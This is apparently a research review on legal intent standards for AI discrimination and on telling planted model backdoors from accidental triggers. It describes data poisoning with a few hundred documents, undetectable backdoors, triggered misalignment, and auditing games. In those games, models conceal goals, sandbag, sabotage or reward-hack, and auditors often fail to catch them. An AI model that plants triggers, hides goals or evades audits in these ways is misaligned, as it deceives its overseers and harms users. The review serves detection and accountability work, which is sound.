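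- On 22 June 2026 she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that she also let one plaintiff allege that the tools use medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for disability.
- In her latest reported ruling, which Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists under 6 July 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question.

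The plaintiffs asked Lin on 14 September to certify the case as a class action, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If that is right, it seriously weakens their case on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

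Workday told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That would answer an accusation that someone wrote an age limit into the software, but not the claim about proxies, because a model can learn to penalize a graduation date without identifying anyone's age.

### The American shift towards intent

The federal government was withdrawing its support for disparate impact claims while Mobley's were advancing in court. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directs agencies to give enforcement of this liability low priority and to review pending cases that rely on it. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on the unequal effects of AI hiring tools. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit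 to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that the agency had deleted that guidance by May 2025. But a president can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII.

The change went further in lending. For decades Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognized an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, removed the test effective 21 July 2026 and declared that the Act doesn't provide for disparate impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by then the agency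 had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

A lender that deliberately uses a neutral variable as a stand-in for race commits disparate treatment, which is illegal. But a lender that masks discrimination this way takes care not to leave direct evidence, so an examiner who looks only for such evidence will catch only careless lenders.

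The CFPB's new rule may not last. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a suit in Washington, D.C., that seeks to overturn it, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation. Under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Opponents of the rule can now use that decision against the government, as Workday tried unsuccessfully to do against the age claims.

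Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, applies the intent standard to AI. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent. If courts read "intent" as the Supreme Court did in *Feeney*, Ash would be the only one of the five firms to break this rule.

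The Texas act also protects a defendant that discovers a violation through its own testing, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). This protection is odd in a law that requires intent, because a firm whose test reveals an accidental age penalty has not violated the discrimination rule. The provision would matter more to a company that discovers one of its managers rigged a model. Ash might also try to invoke it, since its pilot run was a test, but it ran the pilot to choose a discriminatory model rather than to discover one. The act does not affect federal claims, so a Texas employer can still face a disparate impact suit under Title VII.

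Colorado's 2024 AI Act, by contrast, would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unintended effects, so Dogwood could have broken it by carelessness alone. The legislature postponed the act and then, before it took effect, replaced it with a law signed on 14 May 2026. The new law drops the general duty of care without adopting an intent standard like Texas's, and relies mainly on disclosure to the people affected.

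The federal government has also applied a test of intent to political slant in the models it buys. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires that developers "not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a language model's outputs, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can comply partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. These would reveal a written instruction to favour one side, but would be less useful if the slant came from the people who rated answers during fine-tuning. The ban on intentional encoding would not cover a slant that nobody planned.

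Some states still regulate discriminatory effects. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have such an effect (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool.

### The case for and against the shift

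Supporters of the shift object to treating unequal results as discrimination, because groups can differ for many reasons that have nothing to do with the employer or lender. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) says the doctrine requires race-oriented policies to rebalance outcomes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) makes the more legal argument that regulators had stretched the credit statute beyond its wording and relied on theories with no demonstrable link to causation.

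Rebalancing results by race can itself be intentional discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that the city had intentionally discriminated against those who passed, because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been unlawful. A firm that added points to every Black applicant's score to satisfy the four-fifths rule would also break the law, because Title VII expressly forbids adjusting test scores by race.

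But disparate impact law doesn't make every disparity unlawful. Plaintiffs have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity, and the employer can then justify the practice. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* argues that the order rests on a fundamental misunderstanding of the law. Employers can also reduce a disparity without treating individuals differently by race. For example, if the hiring firms trained their model to predict job performance instead of recruiters' past choices, every applicant would still face the same rule.

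AI strengthens the case against an intent-only standard, which suits a world where unequal treatment usually begins with someone's decision to treat people unequally. Training an AI system can produce unequal treatment without anyone deciding on it, and on a scale that no single recruiter could match. An intent-only standard may also give firms less reason to test for unequal treatment. Under that standard, the rejected applicants would have a claim against only one of the five firms, Ash, and only if their lawyers could find the pilot report.

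## Planted backdoors and triggers learned by accident

If the rejected applicants' lawyers cannot find Ash's pilot report, they may look for signs of intent in the model itself. They could not find any in the case of the five firms, because all five models have identical weights, but a real saboteur may leave traces. The most suspicious trace is a trigger, an input that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave, because it resembles a switch that someone installed. But ordinary training also produces triggers, and researchers have had only partial success in telling planted triggers from accidental ones.

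### Backdoors, natural backdoors and misgeneralization

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a model and that a trigger activates. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small language model normally answers questions about capital cities correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. But if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to discover the problem.

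A natural backdoor is a trigger and response that a model learned from ordinary training, without anyone planting them. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, describe one in models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make the model label the whole picture "tennis ball". Models trained on another popular image collection are more likely to label a picture "deer" if antlers are added to it.

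A model misgeneralizes when it learns a rule that fits the training data but does something unintended elsewhere. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a simple video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway. "Get the coin" and "run right" had earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured the rule the researchers intended. A natural backdoor is usually a misgeneralization too, with a trigger specific enough for somebody to exploit.

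Someone who plants a harmful backdoor normally acts with purpose. When a model learns a trigger by accident, nobody intended it, but a developer who discovers it and ships the model anyway may be reckless. An outsider who finds and exploits an accidental trigger also acts with purpose, even if the developer is blameless.

### The same data, with or without a saboteur

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about how the data are structured, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature. They illustrate this by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures, which remained fairly realistic and correctly labelled. Models trained on the altered dataset were more likely to label a picture "cat" if it contained a hat. A dataset that nobody had tampered with could have contained the same pattern if many owners photographed their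 cats in hats.

If an honest photographer and a saboteur produced exactly the same collection, no test could tell the resulting models apart, for the same reason that no test could tell Ash from Elm. Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples such as the hats and the tennis ball, but their formal proofs are about the detector they then build.

Every method of detecting backdoors therefore depends on an assumption, and each assumption can fail:

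- Some methods assume that poisoned examples look unusual in the model's internal activations. An attacker who knows this can avoid it.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which rules out the hat.
- Others assume that training on the poisoned examples doesn't help the model with clean ones. Poisoned examples with correct labels can break this assumption.
- Others assume that the model can rely on patterns too common for an attacker to imitate. Real models also need many rare patterns.

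Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is anything that an input either has or lacks, such as ears or a red square. Let *g*(*k*) be the average score that models give the training label on examples with the feature, when exactly *k* other training examples had it. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

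*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

Suppose 100 pictures with a red square raise the score for "dog" from 0.2 to 0.8 when a square is present. The square's average strength is 0.006 per picture. If 100 pictures with floppy ears raise the score by only 0.1, the ears have a strength of 0.001, so the detector would flag the pictures with squares.

The team tested eight attacks on a standard collection of small images, training 100,000 models for each attack to estimate the strengths. In one attack, the trigger cut accuracy to 19.9% on images that contained it. After the team deleted the 10% of training examples that its detector rated most suspicious and retrained the model, accuracy on those images rose to 85%. The assumption initially failed for one of the eight attacks because there were so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference. Using smaller samples of the data fixed this.

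The detector looks for strong features but cannot determine who put them there. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, the detector would flag the natural one. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a defender should then worry more about the natural feature, because it would make the more effective trigger. That answer works for someone who wants a safe model, but it doesn't help a court decide whether anyone sabotaged the model. The method also requires the training data, and training 100,000 large language models would be impractical.

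### Triggers in models that nobody poisoned

Accidental triggers appear to be common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for them in 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet, most of which classified images or text. They found 315 of these natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. The best existing scanner for planted backdoors found only 65.

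A program that classified film reviews as positive or negative had a one-word trigger. Adding "tomatoes" to positive reviews could make it classify 90% of them as negative. The trigger plausibly came from the name of the review website Rotten Tomatoes, but it would look like a saboteur's code word to someone who found it without knowing that. In an image model, an unplanted patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused about 94% of 50,000 test images to receive the same wrong label. Researchers compared it with a planted patch five times as large.

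Tao and colleagues traced these weaknesses mainly to the datasets. Triggers they built using three models usually worked on models of other designs trained on the same data. A developer who trains a model on a popular public dataset may therefore give it the same triggers as other models trained on that dataset. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) extends this research to models that analyse computer code.

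Some of Tao and colleagues' categories are generous. One type of trigger replaces half of a picture with part of another object, which unsurprisingly changes the label. Another finding is more useful to an investigator: one planted type, which warps the whole image very slightly, had no real natural counterpart. The best natural imitations worked only about 31% of the time on average. Such distortions rarely occur in ordinary photographs, so a model's consistent response to them is good evidence that the backdoor was planted.

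Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, tried to separate planted triggers from natural ones. Their method starts with a trigger that another scanner has found, such as one that makes a model mistake hummingbirds for juncos. It then identifies which of the model's internal features distinguish the two birds and which make up the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the method classes the trigger as natural. In one clean model, a small patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak changed the label of 78% of hummingbird pictures. This trigger counts as natural because the eyes and beak are part of a junco's normal appearance.

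EX-RAY is a method for telling planted backdoors from natural ones, which models learn by accident. It was tested on models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by a US intelligence research agency. In one round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of a leading scanner's false alarms, but raised the scanner's miss rate for planted backdoors by up to 30 percentage points.

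False alarms on that scale would make a scanner's result weak evidence in court. Suppose that one model in 100 has a planted backdoor, and that a scanner flags 95% of those models and 40% of clean ones. The probability that a flagged model really has a planted backdoor is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.40) ≈ 2.3%

Removing 78% of the false alarms without missing any more backdoors would raise the share of alarms that are real backdoors to about 10%. That would justify a closer look at the developer's emails, but it is far below even the civil standard of proof.

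EX-RAY also relies on the saboteur using features foreign to the target. A planted trigger that resembled a junco's beak would probably pass as natural. In language models, even a foreign-looking trigger can work through components the model already uses for normal processing. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with planted triggers that made them switch language. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in the normal choice of output language. Depending on the model, three to six heads were on both lists. An inspector who expects a backdoor to have separate components may not find any.

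### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a sabotaged model can differ from an honest one without the sabotage being detectable, because finding the difference would take an infeasible amount of computation.

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The company could sell these changes to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests would miss the backdoor because applications altered in exactly this way almost never occur by chance.

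Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Their results depend on the inspector's access.

| Inspector's access | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
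| Black-box: inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
| White-box: weights and training data | A simple network built on random cosine waves | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case |
| White-box: weights and training data | A simple network of random ReLU units, a common building block | Finding a planted clique (a hidden, fully connected group in a random network) is hard on average |

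Cryptographers already rely on one-way functions and lattice problems to protect data, and they widely believe the assumptions but have not proved them.

The black-box result relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. This holds even for someone who can read the model's full description, though they might notice that it contains a signature checker.

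In the white-box results, even the model's description does not reveal the backdoor. The dishonest company uses the training data and algorithm that the client specified and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers, so an auditor with a complete copy of the data would find nothing wrong with it. To rule out such a backdoor, the client would need training records that prove where the random numbers came from.

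These white-box proofs cover networks far simpler than the models behind modern chatbots. The random part of the network stays fixed and only the final layer learns, whereas developers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor could survive training of every layer. If their assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method can detect backdoors in every kind of model, but they did not prove that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

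Such a backdoor resembles an adversarial example, a small change to an input that makes an ordinary model err. Most models have adversarial examples that nobody planted, and anyone may be able to find and use them, but using the backdoor requires the key. The backdoor also works on any input, even if honest training would have produced a model with no adversarial examples. The change can be much smaller too. For an input of *d* numbers, natural adversarial examples typically need a change of about √*d*, while the backdoor needs about *d*^*ε* for some small *ε*. If *d* is 10,000 and *ε* is 0.1, that is about 2.5 instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

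The key would be better evidence in court than the weights. If an employee of the training company has a short string of numbers that reliably gets any loan approved, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the string to exist. Whether it incriminates the employee depends on the type of backdoor. In the white-box versions, anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the key and reuse it, so the employee may have copied somebody else's. In the signature version, seeing altered applications doesn't help anyone make new ones, so anyone who can produce them on demand must have obtained the key itself.

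### Side effects that look like sabotage

Newer experiments on language models make accidental triggers look even more like planted ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. After they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user, it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, although none of this was in the fine-tuning data.

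In such a case, the same person can have different states of mind about different harms. A saboteur who wanted insecure code acted purposely with respect to the code. The medical advice was a side effect, and if nobody foresaw it, the saboteur was at most negligent about it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that attempts to remove this general misbehaviour can leave it hidden behind a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well on the standard test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip.

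The same thing happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With insecure code making up 20% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. In a separate experiment, models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code.

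Even a safety measure can create a trigger. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to harmful training examples that presents the behaviour as acceptable, hoping the model won't carry it over to other situations. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could then bring the behaviour back. In an experiment with a model that had learned to impersonate Hitler, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could also bring back the impersonation, even though it means the opposite of the training instruction. An investigator who found that trigger might suspect that someone had planted it as a sick joke, when it actually resulted from an attempt to prevent harm.

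The team put the harmful examples into the data, so these cases are not fully accidental, but nobody designed the harm to spread from recipes to unrelated advice. The results are a realistic warning because companies assemble training data from many sources, and a few bad examples can slip in.

Someone can also deliberately plant a trigger that never appears in the training data. Researchers call a backdoor inductive if the model infers both the trigger and the response by generalizing from other examples. Searching the data for a suspicious phrase would then find nothing, even if someone had chosen the examples to create the backdoor.

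Harmless-looking data can also carry a trait, an effect Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 as subliminal learning. Researchers tell one model to love cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and discard any output that isn't a number. They then fine-tune a second copy of the model on the remaining numbers, and it sometimes shows a preference for cats too. If the trait were harmful, an auditor could read every line of the training data without seeing it.

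Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a routine sentence telling the model its name. One model named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so up to 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but only about 13% of the time without a system prompt. The prompt had become a trigger, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose. Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable tool for a saboteur, but a developer who reuses another model's output could still pass on a trait unknowingly.

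### A few hundred documents

Very little data can be enough to plant a trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. With 250 such documents, the attack worked on models of every size, while 100 were not enough for any of them. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

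The study needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and almost anyone can publish that many web pages. Most experts had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. Anthropic, which makes Claude and took part in the study, cautions that it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

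Small numbers of innocent examples can have comparable effects. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a language model from the research institute Ai2, which has published all of the model's training data. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples taught the model to correct false claims about inventions, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to deny true claims worded the same way. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't.

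Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining the model. The false denials became less common when they removed the 250 examples or added questions about true inventions. The similarity to Souly and colleagues' number is a coincidence, since one study is about initial training on web text and the other is about fine-tuning. But Murray and colleagues' finding means that tracing a strange behaviour to a few hundred examples isn't in itself evidence that somebody planted them. An investigator also has to ask who wrote those examples and why.

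### Features that point towards planting or accident

Investigators can still look for features more typical of planted triggers than of accidental ones. In particular, they can check whether the trigger is arbitrary, how precisely the model responds to it, whether anyone benefits, and whether the behaviour appears gradually or suddenly as the number of relevant training examples grows.

A saboteur has reason to make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, because that helps keep it hidden, but planted backdoors are not always this precise. Souly and colleagues tested planted triggers that made a model switch from English to German, and found that similar-looking phrases rarely had the same effect. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports planted backdoors in two language models that also responded to words other than the original trigger.

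A planted behaviour may appear suddenly because all the planted examples teach the same rule, while an accidental pattern usually competes with examples that contradict it. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the gibberish typically began quite abruptly, after the models had trained on between 100 and 200 poisoned documents. In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiment with a planted red square, however, the effect grew steadily with the number of poisoned images. Their curve averages many models, so it may hide sudden jumps in individual ones.

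| Feature | What planting predicts | What accident predicts | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrariness of the trigger | A phrase or mark with no connection to the response | A trigger that is related to the response | Khaddaj and colleagues planted a hat, an ordinary object; Tao and colleagues found that "tomatoes" worked in a clean model |
| Precision of the response | The exact trigger works and similar inputs don't | Many related inputs work to some extent | Other words also released planted behaviour in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* |
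| Benefit to someone | The response helps the planter or harms a rival | The response helps nobody in particular | Tülu 3 sometimes credits its own maker with rival companies' models, which Murray and colleagues trace to 220 innocent examples |
| Onset as examples increase | Sudden | Gradual | The effect of a planted red square grew gradually in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests; some accidental misbehaviour appeared abruptly in Dubiński and colleagues' |

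Benefit is probably the most tempting of these features to rely on and the easiest to misread. The 220 examples taught Tülu 3 to say who had made it, and the model wrongly applied this to other companies' products. If the training data had not been available, a competitor could have presented the error as deliberate self-promotion. The same ambiguity affects DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that researchers found wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese government.

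Onset is hard to use because measuring it requires copies of the model saved during training, or the data and money to train it again. A plaintiff with just the finished product can test only the other three features.

The features are stronger evidence of a planted backdoor when they occur together. If a meaningless phrase reliably gets one company's loan applications approved, while slight variations of the phrase do nothing, that would be hard to explain as an accident. To calculate the odds, an expert would need to know how often each feature occurs in planted and in accidental triggers, and these experiments don't provide those rates. They also mostly tested backdoors that researchers had planted themselves, and real saboteurs may take more care to make theirs look natural.

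Convincing evidence that a trigger was planted would not by itself show who planted it. An employee could have done it on a manager's orders or in secret. If a few hundred web pages are enough to plant a trigger, an outsider with no access to the company's systems could also have done it.

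## What audits for hidden behaviour have found

Auditors have to find a hidden behaviour before they can establish how it got there, and researchers have mostly tested the first step. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and auditors who don't know what the behaviour is try to identify it. Because the organizers planted the behaviour, they can score the auditors' answers. None of the main auditing experiments of 2025 and 2026 asked auditors to tell planted behaviour from accidental behaviour.

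Looking inside the model doesn't necessarily close this gap. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that evaluators should establish why a model behaves as it does, as well as what it does. But "why" here means the model's internal workings, which can be identical whether or not anyone planted the behaviour.

### Anthropic's game with four teams

In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a model with a hidden goal. The model exploited biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Three of the four teams detected this (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). In the original paper, Samuel Marks and colleagues reported that the three successful teams had the model's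 weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

The game tested whether teams could find hidden behaviour, but it didn't measure false alarms, because every team investigated the same model, which had such behaviour. With four teams, it also can't show how much of the difference in their results came from access and how much from skill.

Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activations. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Success depended on searching the training data and examining activations. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had also used the task to develop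 the agent.

An auditor who finds the training documents responsible for a behaviour has begun to explain how the model acquired it. But the teams and agents had to identify only the goal, not who had written the documents or why.

### Guilty and innocent models

*AuditBench* extends the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The most successful tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0% without access to the weights. Tools that read or altered the model's activations helped the agent with some models but made it less successful with others. Across all the tools, the average success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group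 of models to 22.2% for the hardest.

The scoring was generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark again could not measure a false alarm rate. The underlying model also had accidental quirks, which the researchers did not remove, and an agent would get no credit for reporting one. Researchers could use the benchmark to test whether auditors can tell planted behaviour from accidental behaviour, but its scoring doesn't measure this.

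Some of the audited models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When the agent made two of these models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work there. The agent found the behaviour this way in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on the other. Text generated like this is a clue to what the training data contained, but not to why anyone put it there.

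A model's confession is less useful. One tool altered models' activations to make them more honest, and the auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

An audit is more informative when it includes innocent models, because auditors can then accuse the wrong one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of which would sabotage Anthropic's work. Petri, an automated tool, first ran about 2,100 conversations with the models. In each, one AI model invented a scenario and played the user, the model under test responded, and a third model scored the conversation. A human researcher then had two hours to read the results.

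The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the guilty models and below 50% for the innocent ones. Petri's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three guilty models. The conversations contained clear sabotage by the other two, but it didn't stand out in the averages because the innocent models also misbehaved erratically.

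Of these experiments, this one came closest to separating deliberate from accidental harm. The researcher distinguished models that seemed to be pursuing sabotage from models that were merely erratic, but only by their patterns of behaviour. If one of the saboteurs had picked up its habit from ordinary training data, the researcher would have reached the same verdict from the same conversations. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide from an audit, so the result is little evidence about models that have been.

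Auditors do much worse when the other team tries to fool them. In the game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. They classified only one of five models correctly at first, wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging, and two of five once they could retrain the models. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the game, notes that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors also often miss deliberate sabotage in the records of research projects.

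### Loyalty to one politician

A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organization while otherwise behaving normally. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage users to take extreme, harmful action on behalf of one politician, but only in certain circumstances. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations where those circumstances were present. When the conversation concerned a different politician, they did it at most once in 100 conversations.

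The audits used only inputs and outputs and tested whether auditors could find the loyalty with different amounts of prior knowledge. Five techniques used prepared prompts, with 30 replies for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge.

| What the auditors knew | Detection rate with prepared prompts |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden goals | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
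| The above, and the circumstances that activate this one | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and the politician's name | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

A technique that sometimes works could still detect nothing in 30 replies. If its true detection rate were 10%, this would happen about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). But all five techniques failed on every model at the first three levels, so their detection rates must be very low.

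The prepared prompts produced no false alarms on the untrained versions of the models, once a person had checked the results. False alarms were a serious problem when Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both the politician's name and the activating circumstances. Petri then elicited the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the trained models. But the untrained version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the trained version. With only 20 audits of each, the difference may be chance, but an auditor who saw only the untrained version could easily have concluded that it had been trained to be loyal.

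Comparing politicians worked better. Auditors with full knowledge and prepared prompts got the medium-sized model to seem loyal to the correct politician in 18% of replies, compared with 4% to 8% for four others. A preference for one named person is also harder to explain as an accident than general extremism is. But it wouldn't show that the politician was involved, since an admirer or an enemy could have planted it.

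Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another model read random samples of 100 training conversations and rate how concerning each was.

| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations with the highest rating | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

At the highest of these shares, a sample of 100 conversations would contain about 12 poisoned ones, so the monitor missed more than half of them. But one genuine hit is enough to start an investigation, and a person could check two false alarms per sample in minutes. Sampling would not help much against an attack as small as the one Souly and colleagues studied, because a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain no poisoned ones.

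Poisoned conversations are also better evidence of where a hidden behaviour came from than any of the model's outputs, because an investigator can look into when they were added to the dataset and by whom. However, Lamerton and Roger's monitor only had to flag the conversations, not trace their source.

### Auditors that depend on their instructions

An automated audit can produce very different results for the same model. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test for reward hacking, which in their study meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. They varied which model acted as the auditor and what extra material it received. A panel of three other models scored each conversation from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more cheating. These were the average scores for one model, Grok 4.5, over 20 audits in each condition:

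| Auditor | No extra material | A real codebase | Records of the model's earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same Grok 4.5 model could therefore look almost blameless or like a habitual cheat. Most of the increase in its scores came from giving the auditor a short summary of the earlier test, even without the test records. When Slater and colleagues changed their description of reward hacking, the records had no clear effect. They also found that neither the summary nor the records consistently affected scores for flattery or compliance with harmful instructions.

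An earlier study, *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), found that using the codebases raised a measure of the audits' realism from 4.6% to 32.8% without significantly changing the rate of cheating. Slater and colleagues reran that scenario and found less cheating with the codebases in three of four pairings of auditor and model. When they used the earlier study's yes-or-no grading instead of their own scale, the difference was no longer significant. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how finely each study measured cheating.

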